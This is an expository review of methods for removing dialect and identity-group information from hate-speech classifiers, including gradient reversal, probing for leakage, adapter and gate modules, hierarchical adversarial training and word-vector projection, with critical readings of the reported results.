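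An older version of the method trains all three parts in a single pass. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced it in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) and developed the theory with more coauthors in a longer paper, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). They wanted a classifier trained on one kind of data to work on another, such as reviews of a different type of product, so they hid from it which collection each example came from.

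Neural networks learn by gradients. For each weight, the gradient states how fast the loss would rise if the weight increased slightly, and the program moves the weight a small step the other way. Ganin and Lempitsky placed an extra layer between the encoder and the adversary. When the representation passes forward through this layer, nothing happens to it. When the gradient of the adversary's loss passes back towards the encoder, the layer multiplies it by −λ, where λ is a positive number that the developer chooses. With μ as the step size, the updates are:

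weights of C ← weights of C − μ · (gradient of toxicity loss)

weights of D ← weights of D − μ · (gradient of dialect loss)

weights of H ← weights of H − μ · (gradient of toxicity loss − λ · gradient of dialect loss)

The same dialect loss trains the adversary to predict dialect and the encoder to hide it. For example, an encoder weight might have a toxicity gradient of 0.2 and a dialect gradient of 0.5. Training on toxicity alone would lower this weight. With λ = 1, the combined gradient is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the weight goes up, which hides dialect but makes toxicity detection somewhat worse. With λ = 0.2, the combined gradient is 0.1, so the weight still goes down, but more slowly.

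Gradient reversal is simpler to run than the alternating schedule, but it rewards the encoder for making the adversary's predictions wrong, whereas Xia and colleagues' loss rewards it for making them uncertain. In practice, the adversary is still training, so it can correct these errors.

Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, compared the two methods on the Founta tweets using RoBERTa, a stronger encoder related to BERT. They first trained on equal numbers of AAE and "white-aligned" tweets but kept each dialect's original mix of labels, in which AAE tweets are more often labeled abusive. The untreated model wrongly labeled 8.9% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of white-aligned ones as abusive. Neither method changed these rates much. They were 8.7% and 3.8% with the alternating schedule, and 8.9% and 4.4% with gradient reversal.

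They then rebuilt the training set so that both dialects had the same mix of labels:

| Model trained on the rebuilt set | Accuracy | AAE wrongly called abusive | White-aligned wrongly called abusive | AAE wrongly called hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 77.7% | 10.7% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Alternating schedule | 77.0% | 8.6% | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| Gradient reversal | 74.9% | 8.6% | 5.9% | 3.4% |

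Iftimie and Zinn conclude that the methods work best when each label is equally common in the training set, and the gap in false "abusive" verdicts did shrink, from 5.8 points to 3.9 and 2.7. But writers of AAE gained little. Rebuilding the training set had raised the rate of false "abusive" verdicts on their tweets from 8.9% to 10.7%, so the final rate of 8.6% was only slightly below the original. False "hateful" verdicts on their tweets increased.

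In this experiment, the dialect classifier's accuracy fell from 83% for the untreated model to mostly below 35% after debiasing, but accuracy can be a misleading measure of how much dialect information was removed. The published accuracies imply that only about 17% of the test tweets were in AAE. If Iftimie and Zinn measured dialect accuracy on the same test tweets, a classifier that always answered "white-aligned" would also have scored 83%. And reversing every answer from a classifier with 35% accuracy would raise its accuracy to 65%.

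### An adversary at chance proves little

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) had already objected more generally that the representation may still contain the information even if the adversary really does no better than guessing.

Their tasks were harmless. In the main experiment, a recurrent network predicted whether a tweet had originally contained a positive or a negative emoji, while an adversary with gradient reversal predicted whether the tweet was in African American or standard American English. They balanced the 166,000 training tweets so that guessing would be right half the time on both questions. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new probe, which they call an attacker, on its representations. They gave the attacker the same architecture as the adversary and trained and tested it on the same tweets.

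After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, so dialect seemed to be gone. But the new attacker reached 56.0%, compared with 64.5% for an attacker on a model trained without an adversary. The training had therefore removed some of the dialect information, perhaps a little over half, measured in points above chance. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the new attacker reached 59.7%. Sentiment accuracy fell from 67.4% to 64.7%.

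The same thing happened with other tasks and attributes. In each case the adversary ended near 50%.

| Main task and hidden attribute | New probe, no adversary | New probe, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, dialect | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user, dialect | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

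A likely reason is that the encoder changes whenever the adversary finds a pattern that reveals dialect. The pattern then stops working, so the adversary's score reflects how well it keeps up with the encoder. The attacker, by contrast, can train for as long as needed on an encoder that no longer changes. Elazar and Goldberg tested a different explanation, that the encoder had hidden dialect only in the tweets it trained on, and rejected it because attackers also succeeded on training tweets.

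They tried to strengthen the adversary. Making it larger helped with gender and age but not with dialect in the sentiment task. Raising λ to 5 stopped the sentiment model from learning its task. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the model failed to learn the main task. They also made dialect correlate with sentiment in the training data, which is closer to hate-speech data. Leakage then rose to 73.5% without an adversary, and the best remedy reduced it only to 58.6%.

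Xia and colleagues knew this work and say that adversarial training rarely removes an attribute completely. But their only evidence of removal is the accuracy of the adversary used in training. They did not train a new probe, so it is unknown how much dialect information their encoder kept. They measured the lower false positive rates on the Founta data directly, so that finding does not depend on how much dialect information was removed.

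### Adapters, subnetworks and gates

Researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz later responded to the objection by testing every model with new probes. They also made the removal reversible by putting it in a small module that an operator can switch off, since some inputs are hard to interpret without the hidden attribute. Adversarial training, by contrast, permanently alters the encoder, so anyone who wants to keep the original has to store a second model.

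Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, used adapters, which are small networks inserted into each layer of BERT while BERT's own weights stay fixed. They trained one adapter to detect hate speech and another, with gradient reversal, to hide the writer's dialect. They then froze both and trained a fusion layer, which computes a weighted average of their outputs. Removing the second adapter and the fusion layer restores the original detector.

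In *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks* (Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues, 2022), the module is a list of small changes to the encoder's weights. The debiased model uses the weights θ + δ, where θ is the original weights and nearly all entries of δ are zero. The researchers train δ with three losses, one to keep the hate-speech predictions accurate, one to hide dialect, and one to penalise every non-zero entry. When they trained δ alongside the model, hiding dialect required changes to only 0.18% of BERT's weights, mostly in the upper layers. They also tried adding δ to a finished model.

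Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, replaced the on-off switch with a dial. After each layer of the encoder, a small network computes a value v for every number in the representation, and the module multiplies that number by a gate:

g = 1 − log₂(ω + 1) / (1 + eᵛ)

The operator sets ω between 0 and 1. At ω = 0, every gate equals 1 and nothing changes. At ω = 1, the gate for a number with v = −3 is about 0.05, which almost deletes the number, and the gate for v = 0 is 0.5. At ω = 0.5, the gate for v = 0 is about 0.71. Training uses only ω = 0 and ω = 1, yet probes recovered steadily less dialect information as ω increased.

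All three papers used a subset of about 62,000 Founta tweets and labeled each one African American or white, again with Blodgett and colleagues' model. They measured leakage as balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on the two dialects, so guessing always gives 50%. The table shows results for the base version of BERT. Each cell gives hate-speech accuracy first and the probe's balanced accuracy second, both in percent.

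| Module | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with an adversary | With the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 84.8 / 95.9 | 84.2 / 73.0 | 84.8 / 73.5 |
| Subnetworks, trained with the model | 82.0 / 93.0 | 81.9 / 84.5 | 81.2 / 75.4 |
| Subnetworks, added afterwards | 82.0 / 93.0 | 81.9 / 84.5 | 81.3 / 66.0 |
| Gates at full strength | 81.0 / 92.9 | 81.0 / 84.4 | 81.0 / 67.5 |

Without the modules, a probe can predict the assigned dialect from BERT's representations almost perfectly. The modules lower the probe's score by 18 to 27 points and the detector's accuracy by less than one point. However, only 4% of the tweets are hateful, so a model could miss many more of them with little effect on overall accuracy. About 73% of the tweets are normal, so a program that labelled everything normal would be 73% accurate.

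The table is a poor guide to which module is best. Fine-tuning with an adversary is nominally the same method in all three papers, yet its leakage ranges from 73.0% to 84.5%, which is more than the modules differ from each other. Hauzenberger and colleagues warn that results on this dataset vary widely and suspect that it is too small. Masoudian and colleagues also report the average of five probes, whereas the other two papers report the best of five, and this difference tends to make the gates look slightly better.

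None of the modules reached 50%, so the results do not refute Elazar and Goldberg. Part of the remaining leakage may come from the toxicity label. AAE tweets in the Founta data are labeled toxic more often, so a probe can beat guessing by predicting "African American" whenever the representation indicates abuse. Elazar and Goldberg avoided this by testing their attackers on balanced tweets. The Linz researchers balanced only the training tweets, and it is unclear how much of the leakage they measured would remain in a balanced test.

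Errors matter more than leakage to people whose posts a platform removes, but the three papers report little about errors. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly ensure equal quality of service for different groups. Masoudian and colleagues measured how much the model's rate of correctly recognising each label differed between dialects. This gap shrank slightly on the Founta tweets as they turned up the gates, but across their datasets less leakage did not reliably mean a smaller gap.

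### From dialect to identity terms

Hiding the author's dialect does not help a detector classify the sentence "I am a gay man", but the same procedure can hide the target group if the dialect label z is replaced with a label for the target. The losses, the alternating schedule and gradient reversal stay the same, and a new probe is still needed after training.

Hiding the target group should conflict less with predicting the label than hiding dialect does. In Xia and colleagues' test sets, 71% and 97% of the AAE tweets were labelled toxic. In Civil Comments, the rate for comments about gay and lesbian people is 28%, so a classifier loses less useful information by ignoring the group.

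If annotators wrongly marked harmless AAE tweets as abusive, a fairer model will appear less accurate because its predictions won't match those labels. But Jigsaw's labels passed an audit, so if a method that hides the target lowers accuracy on them, it has probably made the detector worse at finding toxic comments.

Hiding the attribute also may not be the right remedy. Sap and colleagues' annotators judged AAE tweets more fairly when they were thinking about dialect, presumably because they then read the slang as its speakers do. An encoder that hides dialect cannot make that adjustment, and one that hides the target group has the same problem.

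Adversarial training may fail to hide rare identity terms, although a short list of words looks easier to hide than a dialect, which affects spelling and grammar. Elazar and Goldberg's attackers consistently recognised the dialect of tweets such as "Going over Bae house", whose words were rarer than those in tweets on which the attackers disagreed. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words get too few updates during training to lose their association with a group. If that holds for identity terms, adversarial training will work worst for the groups that the data mention least, such as transgender people in Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments.

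## Adversarial training that hides which group is mentioned

An adversary can be trained to predict which group a post mentions, or only whether it mentions one, and this choice affects how much information about the target is hidden. Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, compared several options on Civil Comments, Jigsaw's collection of news comments. They suspected that hiding all information about the target would do harm, because hate speech by definition has a target.

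### The target in the legal definition

The definition they cite comes from European law. The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008), which is still in force, requires member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin, or against members of those groups.

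*A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2020) turns this rule into two questions for annotators, and a post is punishable only if the answer to both is yes. The first is whether the post addresses a protected group, and the second is whether it incites hatred or violence against that group. One of the paper's German examples complains that too few synagogues are on fire, which is punishable. Another calls for left-wingers to be shot, which is not punishable under the decision because political groups are not protected. A post demanding that gay people be castrated is not punishable under it either, because the decision does not cover sexual orientation. Individual countries can prohibit more than the decision does, and platforms' own rules usually do.

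The offence depends on the kind of group targeted, not the particular group. Incitement against Muslims and incitement against Christians are the same offence, so a detector could apply the definition without distinguishing between Muslims and Christians, but it would still need to distinguish a religion from a political party.

Zufall and colleagues' own detector used information about the target group. They trained one set of BERT classifiers to recognise groups and another to recognise incitement, then combined the outputs using the legal rule. This reached an F1 of 0.42, against 0.39 for a single classifier that predicted punishability directly. With only 40 punishable posts in the data, the two approaches performed about equally well, but the combined one lets a moderator see which of the two conditions a post met. In one case, the single classifier wrongly labelled a post as punishable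 when it repeated the word "deport" but named nobody.

There are also practical reasons to keep information about the kind of group. The EU's voluntary code for platforms became part of the Digital Services Act framework in January 2025. The European Commission's *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online +* (2025) encourages the companies that signed it to break down their data by categories such as religion and sexual orientation.

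The wording of hate speech differs between categories as well. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on hate aimed at one group and tested them on hate aimed at others. F1 often fell from over 0.70 to below 0.40. Groups in the same category gave similar results, forming separate clusters for religion, race and ethnicity, and gender and sexuality. The target's category therefore gives a detector some information about which insults and stereotypes are likely to appear.

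### Three levels of target label

Schäfer and colleagues describe the target at three levels. Occurrence is whether a comment mentions any listed group, class is the kind of group (gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, or disability), and identity is which of 24 specific groups the comment mentions. Occurrence and class can be derived automatically from the identity labels already in Civil Comments.

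| Comment | Toxic | Occurrence | Class | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never hire a Muslim, a Black person or a female...ever!" | yes | yes | religion, ethnicity, gender | Muslim, Black, female |
| "The man is a bag of dirt." | yes | yes | gender | male |
| "What a piece of human garbage." | yes | no | none | none |
| "ISIS has killed far more Muslims than Christians." | no | yes | religion | Muslim, Christian |

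The occurrence label is much looser than the legal idea of a target. "The man is a bag of dirt" counts as a mention of men, although the insult has nothing to do with being a man.

The model consists of a BERT encoder and four classifiers, one for toxicity and one for each level. Each classifier is a single linear layer and always trains to predict its own labels. Three numbers, λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, control how the levels affect the encoder H. The update extends the gradient reversal rule from the previous section, with μ again as the step size:

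weights of H ← weights of H − μ · (gradient of toxicity loss − λ₁ · gradient of occurrence loss − λ₂ · gradient of class loss − λ₃ · gradient of identity loss)

When λ is positive, the encoder learns to hide that level, as in ordinary adversarial training. When λ is negative, the two minus signs cancel, and the encoder learns to represent that level. When λ is 0, the classifier has no effect on the encoder.

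One of their settings is λ₁ = −1 and λ₂ = λ₃ = 0.25, which trains the encoder to represent occurrence and hide class and identity. Suppose the gradients for some weight are 0.2 for toxicity, 0.1 for occurrence, 0.8 for class and 1.2 for identity. The combined gradient is 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.2, so the weight goes up. This helps hide the group but slightly worsens toxicity and occurrence detection. Without the two adversaries, the gradient would be 0.3 and the weight would go down.

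If the method worked perfectly, "I hate Muslims" and "I hate Christians" would have the same representation, something like "I hate some group". An adversary for one attribute has no separate setting to keep the fact that a group is mentioned while hiding which one. *Adversarial Discriminator to Mitigate Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, by Park and Cho, uses an adversary of this kind, aimed at gender words.

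### Results on Civil Comments

Schäfer and colleagues trained on 100,000 comments and tested on 42,870. They used other comments to decide when to stop training and to choose the learning rate, and they tried adversaries of four strengths, from 0.10 to 1.00. All scores in the table are F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found):

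F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Toxicity | Occurrence | Class | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, toxicity only | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Identity words masked | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Learns occurrence | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Unlearns occurrence | 0.63 | 0.05 | – | – |
| Unlearns identity | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Learns all three levels | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
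| Learns occurrence and class, unlearns identity | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Learns occurrence, unlearns class and identity | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

Toxicity detection is about equally good in every model except the one with masking, which hides identity words from the encoder. The comparison puts masking at a disadvantage, though, because Schäfer and colleagues automated a method whose inventors had people review the word list. Their version removed 751 words, including "world" and "Europe". Masking with a carefully chosen list might do much better than 0.55. They also chose the strength of each adversary by its results on the test comments, which tends to make the adversarial models look slightly better than they are.

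The paper gives no false positive or false negative rates for individual groups, so we cannot tell from equal F1 whether the detector flags harmless comments about gay people or Muslims less often. Wrongly flagging such comments was the original complaint about Perspective.

### How much identity information remained

Schäfer and colleagues conclude that hiding the class as well as the identity helps, and they use the model in the last row for their worked examples. That model has an identity score of 0.08, compared with 0.07 for the baseline without debiasing.

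The removal is visible only in comparison with models that learned about targets during training. Learning occurrence alone raised the identity score from 0.07 to 0.10, presumably because an encoder can hardly represent that a comment mentions some group without picking up words such as "Muslim" and "gay". Adding the two adversaries lowered the score, but only to 0.06 even at full strength. An identity adversary on its own, without occurrence training, lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.05.

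These small scores are hard to interpret in any case. About 42% of the comments in the development data mention a listed group, so a program that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 0.42 and a recall of 1. That gives an occurrence F1 of 0.59, the same as the baseline's. For the 24 identities, always answering "yes" would score about 0.04, based on the test set's counts, so 0.05, 0.07 and 0.08 are close to what a classifier with no information could get. A classifier could get the occurrence score of 0.05 by answering "no" nearly every time. The baseline's class score of 0.25 is better evidence that the encoder held target information, because always answering "yes" would score at most about 0.19.

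The baseline encoder almost certainly held more information about target groups than these scores suggest. *UNMASK* (2026) found that BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on Civil Comments both used religious keywords and racial or ethnic identifiers as shortcuts in every training run. Perhaps the linear layers in Schäfer and colleagues' model had not trained enough to find the information. They trained for at most ten passes through the data, at learning rates suited to fine-tuning BERT, and Schäfer and colleagues suggest trying separate rates for the encoder and the classifiers. A new probe would have helped to settle this, but neither Schäfer and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues trained one.

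### Training without any comments about religion

The case for the method would be stronger if it helped with groups the classifier has not trained on. To test this, Schäfer and colleagues retrained the models without any comments that mention a religion, then tested them separately on the 7,514 test comments that do.

| Model trained without religion | F1, comments about religion | F1, other comments |
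|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Identity words masked | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Unlearns occurrence | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Unlearns identity | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Learns occurrence and class, unlearns identity | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Learns occurrence, unlearns class and identity | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Three adversarial models gained one or two points on religion and lost one to three points elsewhere. Of the three, the plain identity adversary gained the most and lost the least. The hierarchy, the paper's new idea, did not visibly help here.

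The gains are also too small for a single run to establish. Schäfer and colleagues trained each model once and warn that the scores may not be entirely robust, although they say their conclusions rest on substantial differences. A rise from 0.57 to 0.58 could be close to zero before rounding. When they trained another baseline on more than three times as many comments, its F1 rose by 1.5 points, which they called a slight improvement.

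Other work on toxicity classifiers gives good reason for caution. *Your fairness may vary* (Baldini, Wei and colleagues, 2021) retrained such classifiers from different random starting points and found that fairness can vary even more than accuracy. *WILDS* attributes the larger variation in its own Civil Comments results to measuring them on small subsets of comments.

A similar experiment with repeated runs suggests that the effect may be real but modest. In *Improving Generalization of Hate Speech Detection Systems to Novel Target Groups*, Ludwig, Dolos and colleagues (2022) trained a recurrent network on labelled posts about one kind of target, such as race, and unlabelled posts about another, such as religion. An adversary was trained to tell the two kinds apart. Over five runs, each with a different fifth of the data held back, average F1 on the new target rose from 0.450 to 0.496.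 Slightly more than half of the rise came from balancing the labels and adding training posts made by translating existing ones into another language and back, and the adversary added the other 2.1 points. A method without an adversary, in which the model labels the new posts itself and retrains on those labels, did just as well at 0.498. Unlike Schäfer and colleagues' approach, both methods need posts about the new group.

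Schäfer and colleagues also tested their original models, trained on all groups, on nine other datasets. Average F1 was 0.61 for the baseline and 0.60 or 0.61 for the adversarial models.

In the reported results for less common identities in Civil Comments, adversarial training improved detection in two thirds of cases, but individual results varied widely. On the 260 test comments that mention transgender people, F1 rose by 4 points when the model learned occurrence and unlearned the rest, but fell by 6 points with the identity adversary alone. On the 280 comments about atheists, F1 fell by 4 points with the first model and rose by 3 with the second. If comments mentioning transgender people are toxic as often here as in the full dataset, only about 55 of the 260 are toxic, so a few changed classifications can move F1 by several points. The suspicion that adversarial training works worst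 for rarely mentioned groups remains untested.

### Why hiding every mention did not help

The model trained to unlearn whether a group is mentioned did not improve on comments about religion and lost seven points on other comments. Schäfer and colleagues attribute this to the loss of features the classifier needs, since a mention of a group is useful evidence of toxicity.

Their counts partly support this. In the development data, 61% of toxic comments mention a listed group, compared with 40% of non-toxic comments. About 16% of comments that mention a group are toxic, compared with 8% of those that do not, so mentioning a group is a real but weak sign of toxicity.

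Hiding whether a comment mentions any group probably removes more than that one clue, because other words are correlated with it. Words such as "deport", "marriage" or "bigot" may not reveal a specific group, but they make it more likely that a comment is about one. To defeat an occurrence adversary, an encoder must suppress these words too, including those that help to recognise an attack. An encoder trained against an identity adversary can keep any word that is equally common in comments about different groups.

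This doesn't explain why the same model lost only one point when it trained on the full data. Either occurrence matters much more without religious comments, for no obvious reason, or one of the two runs was unusual.

Civil Comments is also poorly suited to testing the argument from the legal definition, because its labels record toxicity and 39% of the toxic comments in the development data mention no listed group. Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge that the target presumably matters more for hate speech and recommend a test on data that separates hate speech from other offensive language.

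### A comment about a black friend

One of the test comments reads "And I bet Donnie has a black friend, too." Raters considered it harmless, but the baseline classified it as toxic. Schäfer and colleagues examined the classification with LIME, a tool that removes words from a text and estimates each word's contribution from the resulting changes in score. The word "black" had pushed the score up.

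The model that learned occurrence and unlearned class and identity classified the comment correctly. Ideally, its representation would encode that the comment mentions some group, but not that the group is Black people. A mention alone makes toxicity only about 16% likely, and nothing else in the sentence is an insult, so the score should stay well below 0.5. LIME shows that the model also gave weight to other words, most of which counted as evidence that the comment was harmless.

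The verdict is correct, but the model may have reached it without the information a reader would use. The comment mocks a familiar excuse, in which someone accused of racism points to a black friend. With the group hidden, the comment becomes "I bet Donnie has a friend from some group," which no longer makes sense as a joke.

Schäfer and colleagues also edited some comments to mention groups that have no label in the data, such as "Germans have been killing infidels since 624AD and they will not stop". The baseline classified this comment as harmless, while the debiased model classified it as toxic and gave more weight to the word "Germans". The researchers interpret this as better generalisation to new targets. But a model that has learned to represent the mention of any group could also learn to treat any such mention as a sign of toxicity, which would make it biased against Germans too.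 Testing it on harmless comments about Germans would distinguish these explanations, but the paper includes no such comments.

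## Linear projection of word vectors and post embeddings

Linear projection edits the vectors an encoder produces without changing the encoder itself. If one direction in the vector space corresponds to the difference between two groups, setting every vector's component along that direction to zero removes the difference, and the removed component is known exactly. Adversarial training instead changes the encoder, and someone must train a new probe to find out how much information remains. Researchers first applied projection to word vectors and later to embeddings of whole posts.

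### Hard and soft debiasing

A static word embedding gives each word a vector, often of 300 numbers, that stays the same in every sentence. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the vectors pick up stereotypes from the training text. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that vectors trained on Google News completed "he is to doctor as she is to ..." with "nurse".

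They subtracted the vectors of ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", and combined the differences into a single gender direction g with length 1. Hard debiasing takes each word that should be neutral and subtracts its component along g:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

Here w is the word's vector. The method then rescales w′ to length 1.

Suppose vectors have only two numbers, "Muslim" is (1, 0) and "Christian" is (0, 1). Their difference, scaled to length 1, gives g = (0.71, −0.71). If "violence" is (0.8, 0.6), it is closer to "Muslim" than to "Christian". Its component along g is 0.8 × 0.71 − 0.6 × 0.71 ≈ 0.14, and subtracting 0.14 × g leaves (0.7, 0.7), or (0.71, 0.71) after rescaling. "Violence" is now equally close to both groups. A word at (0.6, 0.8) would end up at the same point because only one dimension is left, whereas a real word vector keeps 299 of its 300 dimensions.

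Hard debiasing removes stereotypes from neutral words but does not remove information about the target from a post. It moves the identity terms in a pair to mirror-image positions, so that every neutral word is equally close to both, but deliberately keeps the two terms apart. A hate-speech classifier can therefore still distinguish "Muslim" from "Christian" and learn from its training posts that one of them predicts hate.

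Soft debiasing removes only part of the component. In the example, removing half of it would move "violence" to (0.75, 0.65) before rescaling. The actual method searches for a transformation T that minimises

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

W holds all the word vectors, N holds the vectors of the neutral words, and B holds the identity direction. The first term penalises changes in the similarity between words, and the second penalises any of the identity direction that remains in the neutral words. A very large λ gives the same result as removing the direction completely. Bolukbasi and colleagues used λ = 0.2.

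After hard debiasing, crowdworkers judged 6% of the top 150 "he–she" analogies stereotypical, down from 19%. Soft debiasing reduced this share less. *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini, Lim and colleagues, 2019) extended both methods to race and religion. Because race and religion each have more than two groups, the paper measured how far each identity term lies from the average of its set and removed the few directions that account for most of this variation.

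### Gonen and Goldberg's objection

Goldberg had already shown that dialect survives adversarial training, and *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) raised a similar objection to hard debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 most gender-biased words, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition, and clustered them into two groups by similarity. The clusters matched the words' original gender bias with 99.9% accuracy before hard debiasing and 92.5% accuracy after it.

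Gonen and Goldberg also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted the original bias correctly for 88.9% of them after debiasing and 98.3% before. Debiasing leaves most pairs of words about as similar as they were, so words with the same stereotype stay together. For example, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They conclude that the gender direction is a good way to measure a word's bias but does not determine it.

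Manzini and colleagues repeated part of this test for their own method and found that such clusters remained, although removing more directions weakened them. A hate-speech classifier could therefore still infer from "mosque" and "Ramadan" that a post is about Muslims, even after each word is equally distant from "Muslim" and "Christian".

### Debiased word vectors in a hate-speech detector

In *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether debiased word vectors make a detector fairer. They measured author bias on the English part of the Multilingual Twitter Corpus (83,077 tweets with information about the writers' gender and race) and target bias on the Social Bias Inference Corpus (44,671 posts labelled for offensiveness and target group). They debiased three sets of word vectors (Skipgrams, FastText and GloVe), separately for gender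 and race, and trained a recurrent network on each version. The word vectors stayed fixed during training, so training could not reintroduce bias into them.

They measured bias in the vectors in three ways:

- Mean average cosine similarity (MAC), which despite its name is an average distance, compares identity terms with words that should be neutral. A value of 1 means no association.
- Bias analogy (BA) measures how well pairs such as "male is to doctor as female is to nurse" fit. A value of 0 means no stereotype.
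- Relative negative sentiment association (RNSA) measures whether an identity term is closer to positive or to negative words. It was available only for gender, and 0 is neutral.

Soft debiasing improved MAC in all six combinations of word vectors and attribute but made BA worse in three. Hard debiasing improved BA in five of the six, lowering it from 0.53 to 0.22 for gender in FastText, for example. Sentiment bias was already small and changed little.

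Before debiasing, most of the detectors wrongly flagged women and non-white authors no more often than men and white authors, so there was little author bias to remove. Soft debiasing raised the relative rate of false positives in five of six cases. For women with FastText, which had the largest increase, the odds rose by about 28%, but this was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07). The published coefficients show that hard debiasing raised false positives for women relative to men with two sets of vectors and barely changed them with the third, although Sun and colleagues write that it lowered them. For non-white authors, hard debiasing lowered the relative rate with two sets of vectors and raised it with one.

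The effects on target bias were larger but just as inconsistent. The table converts the regression coefficients into factors. A factor of 2 means that debiasing doubled the odds of missing hate against the group, relative to hate against men or white people.

| Word vectors and method | Hate against women | Hate against Black people | Hate against Asian people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipgrams, hard | 1.98 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
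| Skipgrams, soft | 2.02 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| FastText, hard | 1.52 | 2.51 | 2.05 |
| FastText, soft | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| GloVe, hard | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.60 |
| GloVe, soft | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Soft debiasing appears to help in eight of nine cases, and hard debiasing in four. But only two of the 18 effects are statistically significant, and both are harmful. With Skipgrams, each method roughly doubled the relative odds of missing hate against women. Both results may be due to chance, since 18 tests would produce about one significant result on average if debiasing had no effect. The comparison for race is especially weak because the corpus has only 660 posts targeting white people, with about 100 in the test set. Detection accuracy hardly changed, with F1 for offensive posts falling by at most 2.3 points.

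Sun and colleagues also looked at the offensive posts whose scores rose most after soft debiasing. The score for "Well that's ok-you're a girl", for example, rose from 0.16 to 0.69. They take these increases as evidence that the debiased detector recognises stereotypes better, but they list only posts labelled offensive. If harmless posts about women also got higher scores, the detector may be responding to the topic rather than to stereotypes.

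### Do embedding measures predict the classifier's bias?

If bias measures for word vectors predicted a detector's bias, developers could choose fair word vectors without training a detector on each candidate. Sun and colleagues conclude that the measures reliably predict target bias but not author bias. When word vectors had better MAC and BA values, detectors missed less hate against Asian and Black people relative to white people. When they had better RNSA values, detectors missed less hate against women relative to men. MAC and BA did not predict gender bias.

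This evidence is weaker than the significance levels suggest, because there were only three sets of vectors in three versions each. Each measure therefore has only nine values for gender and nine for race, however many posts the detector classifies. If the regressions treated the posts as independent observations, they probably overstate how certain the relationship is.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues reached a different result in a larger comparison, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). They examined WEAT, a widely used test of how strongly two sets of words are associated, on tasks that included hate-speech detection. According to *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), they produced many English and Spanish embeddings with different amounts of bias, and in most cases found no correlation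 between the bias of the embeddings and that of the resulting systems. WEAT is not one of Sun and colleagues' three measures, so the findings do not strictly conflict. But the detector's errors still need to be checked, even when the embeddings score well on a bias measure.

### Projecting whole posts

Removing the target from a post representation requires projecting the post's vector instead of the vectors of its words. There is no "he" and "she" to subtract here, so the method has to learn the direction from posts with known targets. Iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced, does this in rounds:

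1. Train a linear classifier to predict the group from the vectors. Its weights w define a direction.
2. Remove the component of every vector along w, so that this classifier can no longer tell the vectors apart.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

Ravfogel and colleagues first tried INLP on GloVe word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting a word's gender bias fell from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten directions learned from data lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten defined by word pairs like "she" and "he" lowered it only to 80.7%. The clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found almost disappeared. But a small neural network still predicted the bias with 85% accuracy, and professions kept many of the same neighbours.

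To debias a trained classifier, Ravfogel and colleagues freeze the encoder, apply INLP to its output and retrain only the last layer. They tested this on classifiers that predict the sentiment of tweets in two dialects. INLP lowered accuracy from 76% to 75% when sentiment and dialect were unrelated, and from 84% to 67% when 80% of the happy tweets but only 20% of the sad ones were in African American English.

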